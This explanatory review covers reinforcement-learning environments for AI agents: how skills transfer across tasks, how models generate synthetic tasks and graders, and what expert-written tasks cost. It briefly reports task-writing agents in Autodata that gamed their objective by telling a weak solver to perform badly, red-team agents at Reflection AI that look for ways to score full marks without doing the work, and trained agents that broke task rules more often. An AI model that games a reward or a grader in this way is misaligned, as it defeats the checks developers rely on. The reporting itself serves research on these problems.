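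Tasks and rubrics that models write can also produce gains on professional work, so transfer alone doesn't show that a task needed an expert. *Autodata* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights, trained on 2,800 model-written tasks, scored 0.441 on a legal benchmark, while a model about a hundred times larger scored 0.404. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with model-written rubrics for research tasks improved results on tests of expert reasoning.

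### From PDF questions to office work

Most developers train on a mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell what any one kind contributed. Mehta and Chen trained separate versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion weights, on five of Surge's expert-built datasets. These covered software, complex instructions, office tools, charts and documents. Each version kept the original weights and learned a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

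Each document task has a PDF, a question and a rubric listing the expected values. The agent can turn pages, zoom, search and run code, but it has no mailbox or spreadsheet application. Mehta and Chen tested the model trained on these tasks on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks that another group built around such applications. Its pass rate was 8.0 points higher than the original model's, with a 95% interval of 5.2 to 11.0. The version trained with office tools gained 12.7 points, so training on PDF questions produced nearly two thirds as much improvement.

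One task asked the agent to convert invoices to dollars at the latest available rates and record them in a tracker. The original model failed to find the tracker, used exchange rates from memory, and entered wrong amounts in a new spreadsheet. The document-trained version kept looking, found the tracker, and used the rates listed there by date. During training, values recalled from memory would usually not have matched the rubric, so looking them up had earned higher rewards.

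Counts over all 600 tasks agree with the example. (The starting figures differ slightly because the two versions ran on separate installations of the original model.)

| Measure on AutomationBench | Document training | Office-tool training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the task | 13.5% → 21.5% | 14.8% → 27.5% |
| Never opened the inbox or the chat | 71.5% → 56.8% | 74.3% → 41.2% |
| Never looked for a spreadsheet, on tasks that had one | 27.5% → 11.7% | 24.4% → 7.2% |
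| Broke at least one of the task's rules | 34.7% → 40.0% | 37.3% → 32.5% |

The last row shows a limit to the transfer. Document training made the agent better at finding information, but the agent also broke rules more often. Answering questions about a PDF gives an agent little opportunity to change something it should leave alone. The office-tool tasks give it more opportunity, and their reward falls to zero or below if it makes such a change. Part of the increase may come from the agent doing more, since an agent that gives up early has less chance to break a rule.

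Other gains depended on the tools. Chart training raised the score on Chartography, a chart-reading benchmark, by 11.2 points when the model could crop images and run code, but by only 0.2 points when it couldn't. The model had apparently learned to measure charts with code, not to see them better. Software training raised the score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 6.3 points with the same agent software as in training and by 1.6 points with different agent software, although the intervals for these two figures overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, the change was −0.5 points.

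Mehta and Chen repeated three of the tests with similar results, but they trained each version only once. Neither their study nor the CoreCraft study includes a version trained on cheaper tasks.

### When the gains stay local

Other studies have found much less transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one of five text environments at a time, then tested them in the other four. The environments include a web shop, a search engine and a simulated household. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

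These small averages combine large gains and large losses. Practice with the search engine raised the larger model's score in the web shop from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model had tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Practice in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered the same model's web-shop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. The model came to rely on the list and then struggled to produce valid actions without it. This can't be the full explanation, because the same practice raised the smaller model's web-shop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

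A study led by researchers at Meta found less carryover. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights in one of four environments at a time. Scores in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two studies found opposite effects even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld, the simulated household, raised the larger model's web-shop score from 28.6% to 34.3% in Xi and colleagues' study, but in Liu and colleagues' study it lowered the model's score from 34.4% to 15.2%.

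The most likely reason is that the second model had only recently learned to use the web shop, and a skill that new may be easy to overwrite. The model could barely use the shop at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of training there before the experiment began. They also prepared another starting version with worked examples from three of the environments, including the shop. After ALFWorld training, that version's web-shop score fell only from 38.3% to 30.5%. But the examples left out Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the new version's Sokoban score dropped after training in other environments, while the first version's held steady.

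Liu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the CoreCraft researchers' view that realism produces transfer. Training on Sokoban preserved other abilities better than training in the more realistic ALFWorld. The environments that did best gave the agent a lot of text to read at each step and required long sequences of actions. With only four environments this could be a coincidence, so they tested the first property by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw. With these details, the model scored 17.8% in ALFWorld after web-shop training instead of 10.8%, still below the 25.8% it had scored before training. CoreCraft also has crowded records and long tasks. If those account for its transfer, a program might be able to supply them without an expert.

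These studies may disagree with Surge's as much because of the models as because of the tasks. Surge trained models with 120 and 357 billion weights, while these studies used models with 3 to 8 billion, and a larger model may have more capacity to learn new skills without losing old ones. Surge's outside tests also resemble its training tasks more closely than a web shop resembles a grid world. None of the studies trained the same model on both expert tasks and simple games, which would separate these explanations.

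Developers can limit the damage by training on several environments. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained on all five, one after another or mixed together, kept most of what it learned in each. But adding a harmful environment still lowered scores elsewhere. After a model trained on a crafting game received further training in BabyAI, its web shop score fell from 38.3% to 23.0%.

### Habits and conventions

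Together, these results suggest that training on a narrow task can help with other work if the task rewards a habit that the other work also needs. Reading the available sources before acting helped with both PDFs and office software. Learning a convention such as a 21-day return window helps only where that convention applies, and relying on a list of permitted actions can be harmful where there is no list.

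An agent trained on customs tasks might memorise the tariff code for plastic filament, which is useful only for filament. It might also learn to read the chapter notes before choosing a code, and to search the shipment's folder for the importer's product list. Those habits could help with insurance claims. Varying the products and documents between tasks, much as Tian and colleagues suggest for private rules, would make memorised codes less useful, so it should also help skills carry over to other work.

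Useful habits can also make some answers worse. In Mehta and Chen's study, training on complex instructions made the model more careful about formatting, and the share of answers with unrequested bold type fell from 17.1% to 5.8%. But when a prompt asked for each line to be indented further than the last, the trained model put the lines in a code block more often. The markers around the block broke the pattern, and the share of answers that satisfied this request fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

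Barber and Denain's interviewees advised that tasks should share skills, which fits the importance of common habits. One founder also told them that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. By contrast, the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) finds strong transfer from mathematics, code and science, and little from abstract logic. It attributes the strong transfer to how often those subjects appear in the text that models first learn from. It also warns that training only on very hard problems, such as competition mathematics, can lower scores on simpler tasks such as basic programming.

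Both views could be right, because they concern different kinds of transfer. The survey discusses reasoning across academic subjects, while a founder who sells environments is more likely to be thinking of office work. A competition problem usually states everything the solver needs, so it gives a model no practice in noticing that a price list is missing or in looking for it. A direct test would be to run a mathematics-trained model on AutomationBench and count how often it opens the inbox.

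## Can models write the tasks instead of experts?

Whoever writes a task also has to supply its answer key or grader. A model therefore seems unable to write a useful task beyond its own ability, because it wouldn't know what a correct result looks like. If so, it could still write tasks for weaker models, but only people could write them for the strongest models.

### Why an author can set a task it can't solve

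Writing a task and solving it are different skills whenever a result is easier to check than to produce, which the objection overlooks. Solutions to RLVE's Sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to find, and in self-play, results are checked against the rules of the game.

A task author can also start from the solution. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that turns working software projects into tasks. The agent picks a substantial feature, deletes its code and tests, and writes an instruction to rebuild it. New hidden tests must fail while the feature is missing and pass once the original code is restored. The feature may have taken programmers weeks to write, but the agent only had to find and remove it. Other agents then search the project for surviving copies of the deleted code, since a solver could pass by finding one.

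Finally, a task's author may know something that the solver has to work out. In the customs example, a model could take a public ruling, which states the correct code for a product, and write an invoice for the same product without the ruling's reasoning. The model could copy the code from the ruling, but the solver would have to derive it from the tariff notes. The expertise still comes from the customs officials who made the ruling.

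### How DeepSeek built its synthetic tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its December 2025 model, describes a pipeline that relies mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent receives a category, such as trip planning, and fills a database with information from the internet about hotels, restaurants and attractions. It writes tools for searching the database, then proposes a simple task and writes one program to solve it and another to check the result.

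The solving program can only call the tools and do calculations. It can't read the database directly, so its success shows that the task can be solved with those tools. If its result fails the check, the agent revises one of the programs. Once it passes, the agent makes the task harder and updates both programs, adding tools if necessary.

One of the finished tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. On the second day, if the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two meals must cost less than 350 yuan together, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. If a city has 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 20 attractions, a single day there allows 980,000 combinations of hotel, lunch, dinner and attraction, but checking one takes only a few look-ups.

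DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. It then tested four models on a random sample of 50 tasks:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 82% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote the tasks and scored 12% on them, which directly answers the objection. A low score could also mean that many tasks are broken, but GPT-5 solved 82% of them within four attempts, so at most about 18% of the sample can be impossible if the checkers are right. The 100-attempt filter is a weaker safeguard, because a checker that wrongly passes 2% of incorrect attempts would keep about 87% of impossible tasks in the set.

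All four models are now old, but *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar result from October 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved only about 60% of the paper's synthetic computer tasks on the first attempt. Together, the three openly available models that helped create the tasks could solve more than 95% of them using several kinds of agent software. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in solving the tasks reliably than in solving them at all.

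To see whether such tasks teach general skills, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had received only supervised training and trained it on the synthetic tasks alone. DeepSeek reported substantial improvements on three outside tests of tool use, τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. Reinforcement learning on code and search tasks alone did not improve those scores, even though the code tasks came from real projects. DeepSeek didn't match the amounts of training, so the result suggests that a wider range of tasks helps but doesn't show that synthetic tasks are better than real ones.

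### Tasks that come out too easy or too hard

DeepSeek's agent could raise the difficulty step by step because a program checked every version. A model that writes an open-ended question from a single prompt often misjudges its difficulty. Meta's *Autodata* measured this with two solvers, one with 4 billion weights and one with 397 billion. A third model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions and rubrics.

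Questions based on computer science papers were too easy, and the small model did almost as well on them as the large one. Questions based on court opinions and other legal documents were too hard, and the small model often scored zero on at least four of its five attempts.

To fix this, both solvers try each question several times, a judge explains what is wrong with it, and the author writes another, in a loop. In computer science, an accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of failures happened because the question was too easy. The author usually asked for a high-level summary at first, and later asked about particular steps of an algorithm or reasons for a design choice.

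| | Single prompt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science questions: small model's score | 0.677 | 0.458 |
| Computer science questions: large model's score | 0.696 | 0.772 |
| Legal questions: small model's score | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Legal questions: large model's score | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Small model after training, computer science test | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| Small model after training, legal test | 0.377 | 0.441 |

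The training comparisons used equal numbers of questions, 1,300 of each kind in computer science and 2,800 in law. Before training, the small model scored 0.366 on the computer science test and 0.280 on the legal one. The computer science test came from the same loop as the better training set, and Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, rewarded the answers and graded the test. The legal result is more convincing because the test, PRBench-Legal, uses experts' rubrics, and GPT-5, an independent grader, produced the scores in the table. Even in law, single-prompt questions account for about 60% of the total gain.

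The gains were much smaller in mathematics and physics. On an outside benchmark, the small model went from 50.4% to 51.5% after training with the loop's problems and to 51.1% with ordinary synthetic ones. On held-out problems from the loop, 55% of the newly correct answers were to problems where the untrained model had run out of space before finishing. Much of the improvement therefore came from shorter reasoning.

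A weaker form of the objection also applies to the loop. The loop needs a solver that does well on the task, and for the best available model there is no stronger solver. *Autodata* suggests using one model in both roles and giving the "strong" version more computing time or extra information. That may work, but in these experiments the strong solver was about a hundred times larger than the weak one.

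A task can also contain too much instruction. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's first drafts tended to spell out the procedure, such as checking the logs, verifying the state of the database and undoing the latest change. A capable agent follows the list, so its attempts are nearly alike and earn nearly the same score, which leaves GRPO little to compare. The paper expresses this as an upper limit on the average update, equal to the typical size of a single step's update multiplied by the spread of the advantages.

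Lyu and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite each instruction to leave out the decisive details. For example, the agent is told only that the checkout service is failing again. A simulated user knows that a new version has just gone live and that the server ran out of memory, but reveals this only if the agent asks. The agent can obtain these facts, unlike the private rules that Tian and colleagues withheld.

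They tested the change on a model with 8 billion weights. After training on mathematics and search problems alone, it averaged 28.8% across the three parts of τ²-Bench. Adding synthetic tool tasks with full instructions left it at 28.7%, while adding the versions with hidden details raised it to 43.3%. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the same three training mixes scored 37.9, 39.1 and 42.6. But the fully specified tasks also had no simulated user, and τ²-Bench tests customer service, so practice in asking questions could explain much of the gain there, whether or not the attempts had become more varied.

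### Synthetic office work

In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba applied the same ideas to office work on a much larger scale, generating 64,888 environments. One agent prepares the files, the tools and a simulated user. Another builds the grader in a separate workspace, so that the grader doesn't repeat the first agent's assumptions. A third runs the whole task and sends each fault back to the agent responsible. Before release, the grader must accept a reference solution and reject versions that are incomplete, malformed or untouched.

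The simulated user can also change the work midway. For example, the user may replace the source spreadsheet after seeing a first analysis, and the agent has to notice and redo the affected parts.

The group recorded 77,729 attempts and kept 24,732 after removing failures, incomplete records and unsupported claims of success. It used 17,312 of them as worked examples for three Qwen models, then trained the models with GRPO in 2,873 of the environments.

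| Model | Average on six benchmarks | Full passes on Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights | 36.3 → 44.9 | 0.7% → 4.3% |
| 27 billion weights | 54.8 → 61.2 | 8.5% → 10.6% |
| 35 billion weights | 52.5 → 56.7 | 5.0% → 8.5% |

Scores rose in 17 of 18 comparisons. Each compared the trained model with the same model before this training, not with a version trained on an equal amount of other material, so the results show that the environments are useful but not that they are better than alternatives. One of the six benchmarks, PawBench, also comes from the software group that released the trained models. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, the trained models still failed about nine times in ten.

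Training on synthetic copies of websites can improve a model's performance on the real ones. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that training on attempts recorded in copies of four websites, including Apple's and GitHub's, raised the success rate on the live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%.

### When statistical theory supplies the answer key

In some fields, established theory can replace an answer key written by a person. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) used theory this way in *Fisher-R1* to train an agent in hypothesis testing, the procedure scientists use to decide whether data support an effect. The usual output is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The wrong test can produce a convincing p-value for a false conclusion. In one cancer dataset, a few extreme points made two quantities look related under linear regression, but a rank-based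 test found no significant relationship.

A language model writes a research question and a program that simulates a suitable dataset. The program then runs the standard statistical test for that kind of data, and the result becomes the answer key. The solver sees the question and the data but not how the data was generated, so it has to choose the test itself. The researchers produced 8,642 tasks by varying the method, setting, sample size, effect strength and wording. Statisticians had already worked out which test suits which data, so the language model didn't have to discover this.

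Miao and colleagues tested the agent on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks built from published studies in economics and biology and from biostatistics teaching materials. Reviewers trained in statistics audited every task. In the table, an answer counts as correct if its conclusion is right and its p-value is close to the reference.

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 36.3% | 13.2% |
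| With worked examples only | 30.2% | 14.3% |
| With reinforcement learning only | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| With both (Fisher-R1-7B) | 65.7% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 30.5% |

Training on simulated data thus enabled a small model to match GPT-5.4, a much larger model from March 2026, on real research questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the worked examples. Much of the improvement came from the small model finishing more of its analyses. In one run through the benchmark, operational failures such as incomplete analyses fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method fell from 50 to 29.

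The agent remained weak on messy data. It solved 57.2% of the tasks with clean data but only 23.1% of those with added problems such as outliers, although its training tasks had included similar problems. Deciding whether a strange value is a typing error or a patient's real measurement often requires knowing how the data was collected, which can't be learned from statistical theory.

### How far laboratories have automated the work

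Lyu and colleagues conclude that synthetic data are now the core of reinforcement learning for agents, based on the technical reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax's models. They add that these laboratories release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they make them. DeepSeek's figures support their conclusion about synthetic data, since models wrote the instructions for 64% of the about 85,000 agent tasks in its training mix. Most of those were search questions, which an agent wrote after exploring an obscure subject on the real web.

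By October 2026, agents were also building tasks for the professions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a process that began with a survey of common professional tasks. Agents then generated the files and databases for thousands of simulated workplaces, wrote the tasks and refined the rubrics. An earlier version of the model graded the attempts.

The *Beam* report, from November 2026, gives the fullest account of how these sources compare. Reflection AI gathered several million tasks from open collections, outside vendors and its own generators, and cut them to nearly one million. It found that the open collections needed heavy filtering. It describes vendors' tasks as difficult and high-quality "but expensive". It says its own pipelines met its needs for quality, difficulty and scale, though it still used vendors' tasks alongside its own for command-line work. It doesn't say what share of the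 tasks came from each source.

Models also do most of Reflection's checking. For a software task, one agent lists everything the instruction requires before looking at the hidden tests, then tries to pass those tests with incomplete work. Another looks for a reasonable solution that the tests would wrongly reject. For command-line tasks, an agent with a list of known tricks tries to get full marks without doing the work, and Reflection discards every task where the agent succeeds.

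Expert annotators checked the automated reviews, measuring how well they worked and where they departed from their intended purpose. Reflection also improved its checks after finding flaws in whole batches of tasks, such as synthetic tasks built around a sealed program that the agent could take apart.

The filters also limit difficulty. Reflection drops any command-line task that a strong model can't solve within a set number of attempts, even though a person might be able to solve it.

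### What people still contribute

Someone has to notice what a generator leaves out. Cowork-Gym's subject list has 14 broad categories, with office work and software the largest. Its health care category has two branches, medical policy and pet care. A hospital pharmacist would spot the gap immediately, but nothing leads the agents that fill in the categories to check them. Zou and colleagues themselves warn against treating the collection's size as representative coverage.

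People aren't necessarily better than models at producing long lists of possible tasks. In *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026), three researchers with doctoral-level training failed to write a varied, high-quality set of task types even in their own fields, while language models did so easily. It might make sense for a model to propose several hundred task types and for a practitioner to remove the unrealistic ones and add what is missing.

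Experts' knowledge of unwritten conventions is harder to replace. A model can invent a company's accounting manual, but it can't know which shortcuts real customs brokers take if nobody has written them down. Many synthetic tasks draw on experts' public work, such as the court opinions behind *Autodata*'s legal questions and the financial reports in Cowork-Gym, and a model has much less to work with in fields where experts have published little.

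Standards of quality can go wrong in the same way. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that model judges, and even rubrics written by models, systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. Training on such scores would make a model's writing worse. The proposed solution is to train a grader to rank published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above the output of current models. This again uses existing expertise, so it needs no new work from experts.

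Graders also need to be checked by someone outside the system that made them. The agents in *Autodata* sometimes cheated by telling the weak solver to perform badly, which created the required score gap without improving the question. The researchers added constraints to prevent this, and they think removing people from the process completely is unlikely to be desirable. Zou and colleagues call for larger human audits to measure how often their graders wrongly accept or reject work.

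Published audits of model-written tasks are small. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), three expert reviewers examined 47 synthetic tasks and rated 97.8% of them correct but only 37.8% creative. With so few tasks, the true error rate could be around 10%.

### The missing comparison

None of these projects trained the same model on equal numbers of expert-written and model-written tasks, or spent equal amounts on each. The CoreCraft experiment had no synthetic version, and the projects in this section had no expert version. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four methods using 100 verified environments from each, but all four were synthetic. Each method used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and produced about 200 candidates to get 100 that passed.

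The routing study found almost no difference between synthetic data and a hand-checked set. However, a language model had also written the hand-checked examples, and the study trained a program that chooses which model should answer a question. The medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues is still the closest match, but it compared rubrics for the same prompts, so it tested who should write the grader rather than who should write the task.

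## When is an expensive expert-written task worth buying?

Without a direct comparison of expert-written and model-written tasks, the case for paying more per task rests mainly on cost calculations. The best known comes from Mechanize, a startup that builds software engineering environments. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers spend so much on computing power for each task that buying cheaper tasks costs more than it saves.

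They assume that one attempt at a demanding task uses 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the list price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, that attempt costs $7.50 and a group of 64 attempts costs $480. They also assume that a developer uses each task in five runs, including both research experiments and the training of released models, for a total of $2,400. A developer who buys a poor task for $100 may then waste $2,400 training on it.

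In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that a typical attempt used about 100,000 tokens, and forecast a rise to 500,000 within a year. They therefore thought labs should already be paying about $500 per task, and predicted "a few thousand dollars" within about a year. They also expected labs to move from program-generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on the work. Mechanize sells environments, and the article ends with a job advertisement for people to build them, so its assumptions need checking.

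### What developers pay

In early 2026, most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a task cost $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. At the $95 an hour that GPQA's contractors earned, $200 to $2,000 would pay for 2 to 21 hours of an expert's time, before adding the cost of checking and the vendor's profit.

The environment a task runs in costs extra. Kourabi and Patel report that a clone of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack, which adds $1,000 to each task if the replica supports 300 tasks. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A model learns no more from an exclusive task, so the buyer is paying extra to keep the task from competitors.

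These prices were below Mechanize's forecast, though the forecast period had about half a year left. Later figures don't clearly support the forecast, though none of them measures quite the same thing. In May 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he had heard of American labs spending more than $10 million on single environments. That is hearsay, and the price per task depends on how many tasks such an environment holds. At $10 million, an environment would cost $20,000 per task if it held 500 tasks and $1,000 per task if it held 10,000.

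The most recent prices come from China. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the country's data trade, reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430) for an item that includes a real user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for complex work across several tools. Expert labour is cheap there, and Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan for tasks that can take hours.

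On this evidence, the price forecast was probably too high for a typical task, although some tasks cost several thousand dollars. The expected move away from generated tasks hasn't happened at DeepSeek or Reflection AI, which both rely heavily on them. The prediction about full-time experts has been more accurate, since Huxiu reports that the data company Handshake AI now employs about 800 of them.

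### The cost of a useful task

A simple formula shows when a high price makes sense:

cost per useful task = (price + compute) ÷ share of tasks that are useful

A task is useful if the model learns from it what the developer intended. Suppose a customs task costs $100 if a model writes it and a broker glances at it, and $1,500 if one broker writes it and a second broker solves it independently. In this example, 30% of the $100 tasks and 70% of the $1,500 tasks are useful.

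| Compute spent on each task | Cost per useful task at $100 each | Cost per useful task at $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $667 | $2,286 |
| $480 (one run at Mechanize's figures) | $1,933 | $2,829 |
| $950 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| $2,400 (five runs) | $8,333 | $5,571 |

The expensive task is the better buy only if the developer spends more than $950 on compute for each task. Small research projects usually spend far less, so cheap tasks suit them.

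The shares of 30% and 70% are assumptions, and which tasks are the better buy depends heavily on them. If 45% of the cheap tasks were useful, they would be the better buy even with $2,400 of compute. Researchers have rarely measured the share of tasks that are useful. Verification rates like the one in *Envs-FORGE* don't measure it, because a model may learn nothing from an environment that passes verification.

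Huxiu reports that large Chinese buyers train a model with and without one supplier's data, compare the results, and permanently drop suppliers whose data don't help. This comes close to measuring usefulness, but only for a whole batch. The same batch often helps at one company and fails at another, so the useful share depends on the buyer's model as well as on the tasks.

### Is $2,400 the right figure?

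Erdil and colleagues use the list price because a chip that is busy with training can't serve paying customers. This is reasonable if customers are waiting for the capacity. Otherwise the true cost is what the developer pays to run its chips, which is lower because the list price includes a margin. If the list price is three times the running cost, the $2,400 falls to $800, and the cheap task is slightly the better buy. Smaller groups also reduce the cost. With 16 attempts instead of 64, the five runs cost $600 at the list price.

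Two weeks after Mechanize's article, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a much lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guesses that training on a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in all. Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within his range, so the two estimates differ in the cost per attempt. With Greenblatt's figures, the $1,500 task in the example is worth its price only at the very top of his cost range.

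The formula also assumes that the developer spends the full amount on every bad task, but the developer can easily avoid this by trying each task first. Eight trial attempts cost $60 at Mechanize's prices and expose many of the tasks that a model always passes or always fails. If the trial caught every bad task and kept every good one, a useful task would cost $2,933 from the cheap supply and $4,629 from the expensive one. The cheap tasks remain the better buy as long as the trial catches more than about 63% of the bad ones.

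However, a trial can't reliably catch tasks with faulty graders, because a model that has found a loophole will pass some attempts and fail others, just as it would on a good task. It may also screen out valuable tasks that the model rarely passes. Since a few cheap attempts give a rough measure of difficulty, an expert's time is probably better spent on making the grader and answer key sound than on making the task hard.

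Erdil and colleagues argue more broadly that data and compute are complements, so a developer who spends heavily on one and neglects the other wastes most of the money. But a developer can also spend more on data by buying more tasks at the same price, and in the RLVE experiments, adding environments kept improving the results. The number of tasks a developer needs also limits how much it can pay for each one. Reflection AI's collection held nearly one million tasks, which would have cost about $1 billion at $1,000 each. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than that on environments over a year, but few developers could spend that much.

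Greenblatt points out that builders often make environments in batches, where one piece of work produces many similar environments. A customs broker might charge $15,000 to design a family of shipments, including the tricky distinctions, and a program could then generate 100 versions, which brings the broker's fee to $150 per version. A model would learn less from the hundredth version than from the first, but far more training attempts would use the broker's knowledge.

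### How long a task lasts

A task that is useful for only one run has to recover its whole price in that run. In the example, the cheap task then costs $1,933 and the expensive one $2,829. The expensive task becomes as good a value as the cheap one after about two runs, and a much better value after five.

A task can remain useful after a model learns to solve it, because the next training run may start from an earlier version of the model that still fails it. Several research runs can therefore use the same task within one model generation. The task loses most of its value once a new model can solve it before reinforcement learning begins. Greenblatt also notes that environments can be reused but may eventually become obsolete.

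It is worth paying more for a task that stays useful as models improve. If a task scores speed or quality, the developer can raise the pass mark for a stronger model without hiring the expert again. Kourabi and Patel describe website clones as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models, and a lab can add new tasks to a clone when the old ones become too easy. Labs also keep records of past attempts and use them in earlier stages of training, so even a saturated task has produced useful training data.

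### Why supply is hard to expand

There are plenty of experts to hire. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Some work ten hours a week and others more than forty. Managing them is harder than finding them, and the founder of one company told Barber and Denain that its revenue was limited only by how fast it could produce more tasks of the required quality.

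Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software to stop them from cutting corners, and Futurism reports that the company caught some of them using AI to rate the output of AI models. Time tracking can show that a broker spent three hours on a shipment, but not whether the broker or a chatbot chose the products.

Subcontracting can remove the expertise altogether. Huxiu describes an order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming items at 50 yuan each. The first contractor passed it on at 30 yuan an item and the second at 12 to 15, and the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3. The buyer could check only 3% to 5% of the items, so the contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts.

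The buyer had in effect paid 1,000 yuan for each carefully made item, the same as the lowest quote for items with a real user's actions. The trick depends on the buyer checking the start of the batch. In a random sample of 20 items, about 19 would have come from a script, and a specialist would probably have noticed.

A high price is weak evidence of expertise, and so is a low pass rate. Huxiu cites the researcher Jinyan Su, who says many small vendors sell almost nothing but synthetic data, sometimes after a quick human check. It also reports that, to create demand for their data, some companies publish benchmarks on which models do badly. They get the low scores by writing vague instructions, using graders that reject valid solutions, or combining unrelated tasks into one long task.

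Buyers have responded in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to lower prices through competition, while OpenAI buys from fewer vendors and is building its own team to avoid paying their margins. Chinese labs told Lambert that the data they could buy was relatively poor, so their researchers often build environments themselves. But EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That total covers much more than environments, and the labs' complaint may be mostly about Chinese suppliers.

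### Would better environments speed up progress?

Greenblatt thinks better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are "already priced into the existing trend". His post replies to people who expected good environments to bring more than a fair return on their price. They argued in 2025 that labs had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, so capabilities would jump once labs obtained good ones.

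He reasons that a steady trend consists of many advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it, and that progress would slow without them. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly large-scale training on text. Labs that put more effort into environments also have to take it from other work that was probably almost as productive.

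Greenblatt accepts that most of the benefit may still have been to come, because labs had only just begun to take environments seriously, but sees little public evidence for this. Todd found that progress in 2026 exceeded most forecasts, but this doesn't show that environments were the cause, because labs were also using more computing power and better training methods.

Greenblatt probably underestimated how soon AI could automate environment building. He guessed that AI might need about three more years before it could build high-quality environments mostly on its own. Just over a year later, agents at Reflection AI and Alibaba were building and checking large numbers of tasks, though audits of the tasks' quality are still limited.

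His argument weakens the case for paying above the break-even price in the hope of a sudden leap, but it isn't a reason to stop buying expensive tasks. He expects environment quality to matter a great deal and thinks it could be reasonable to spend the same order of magnitude on an environment as on the compute used to train with it. If better environments are part of the trend, a lab that stops improving its own will probably fall behind.
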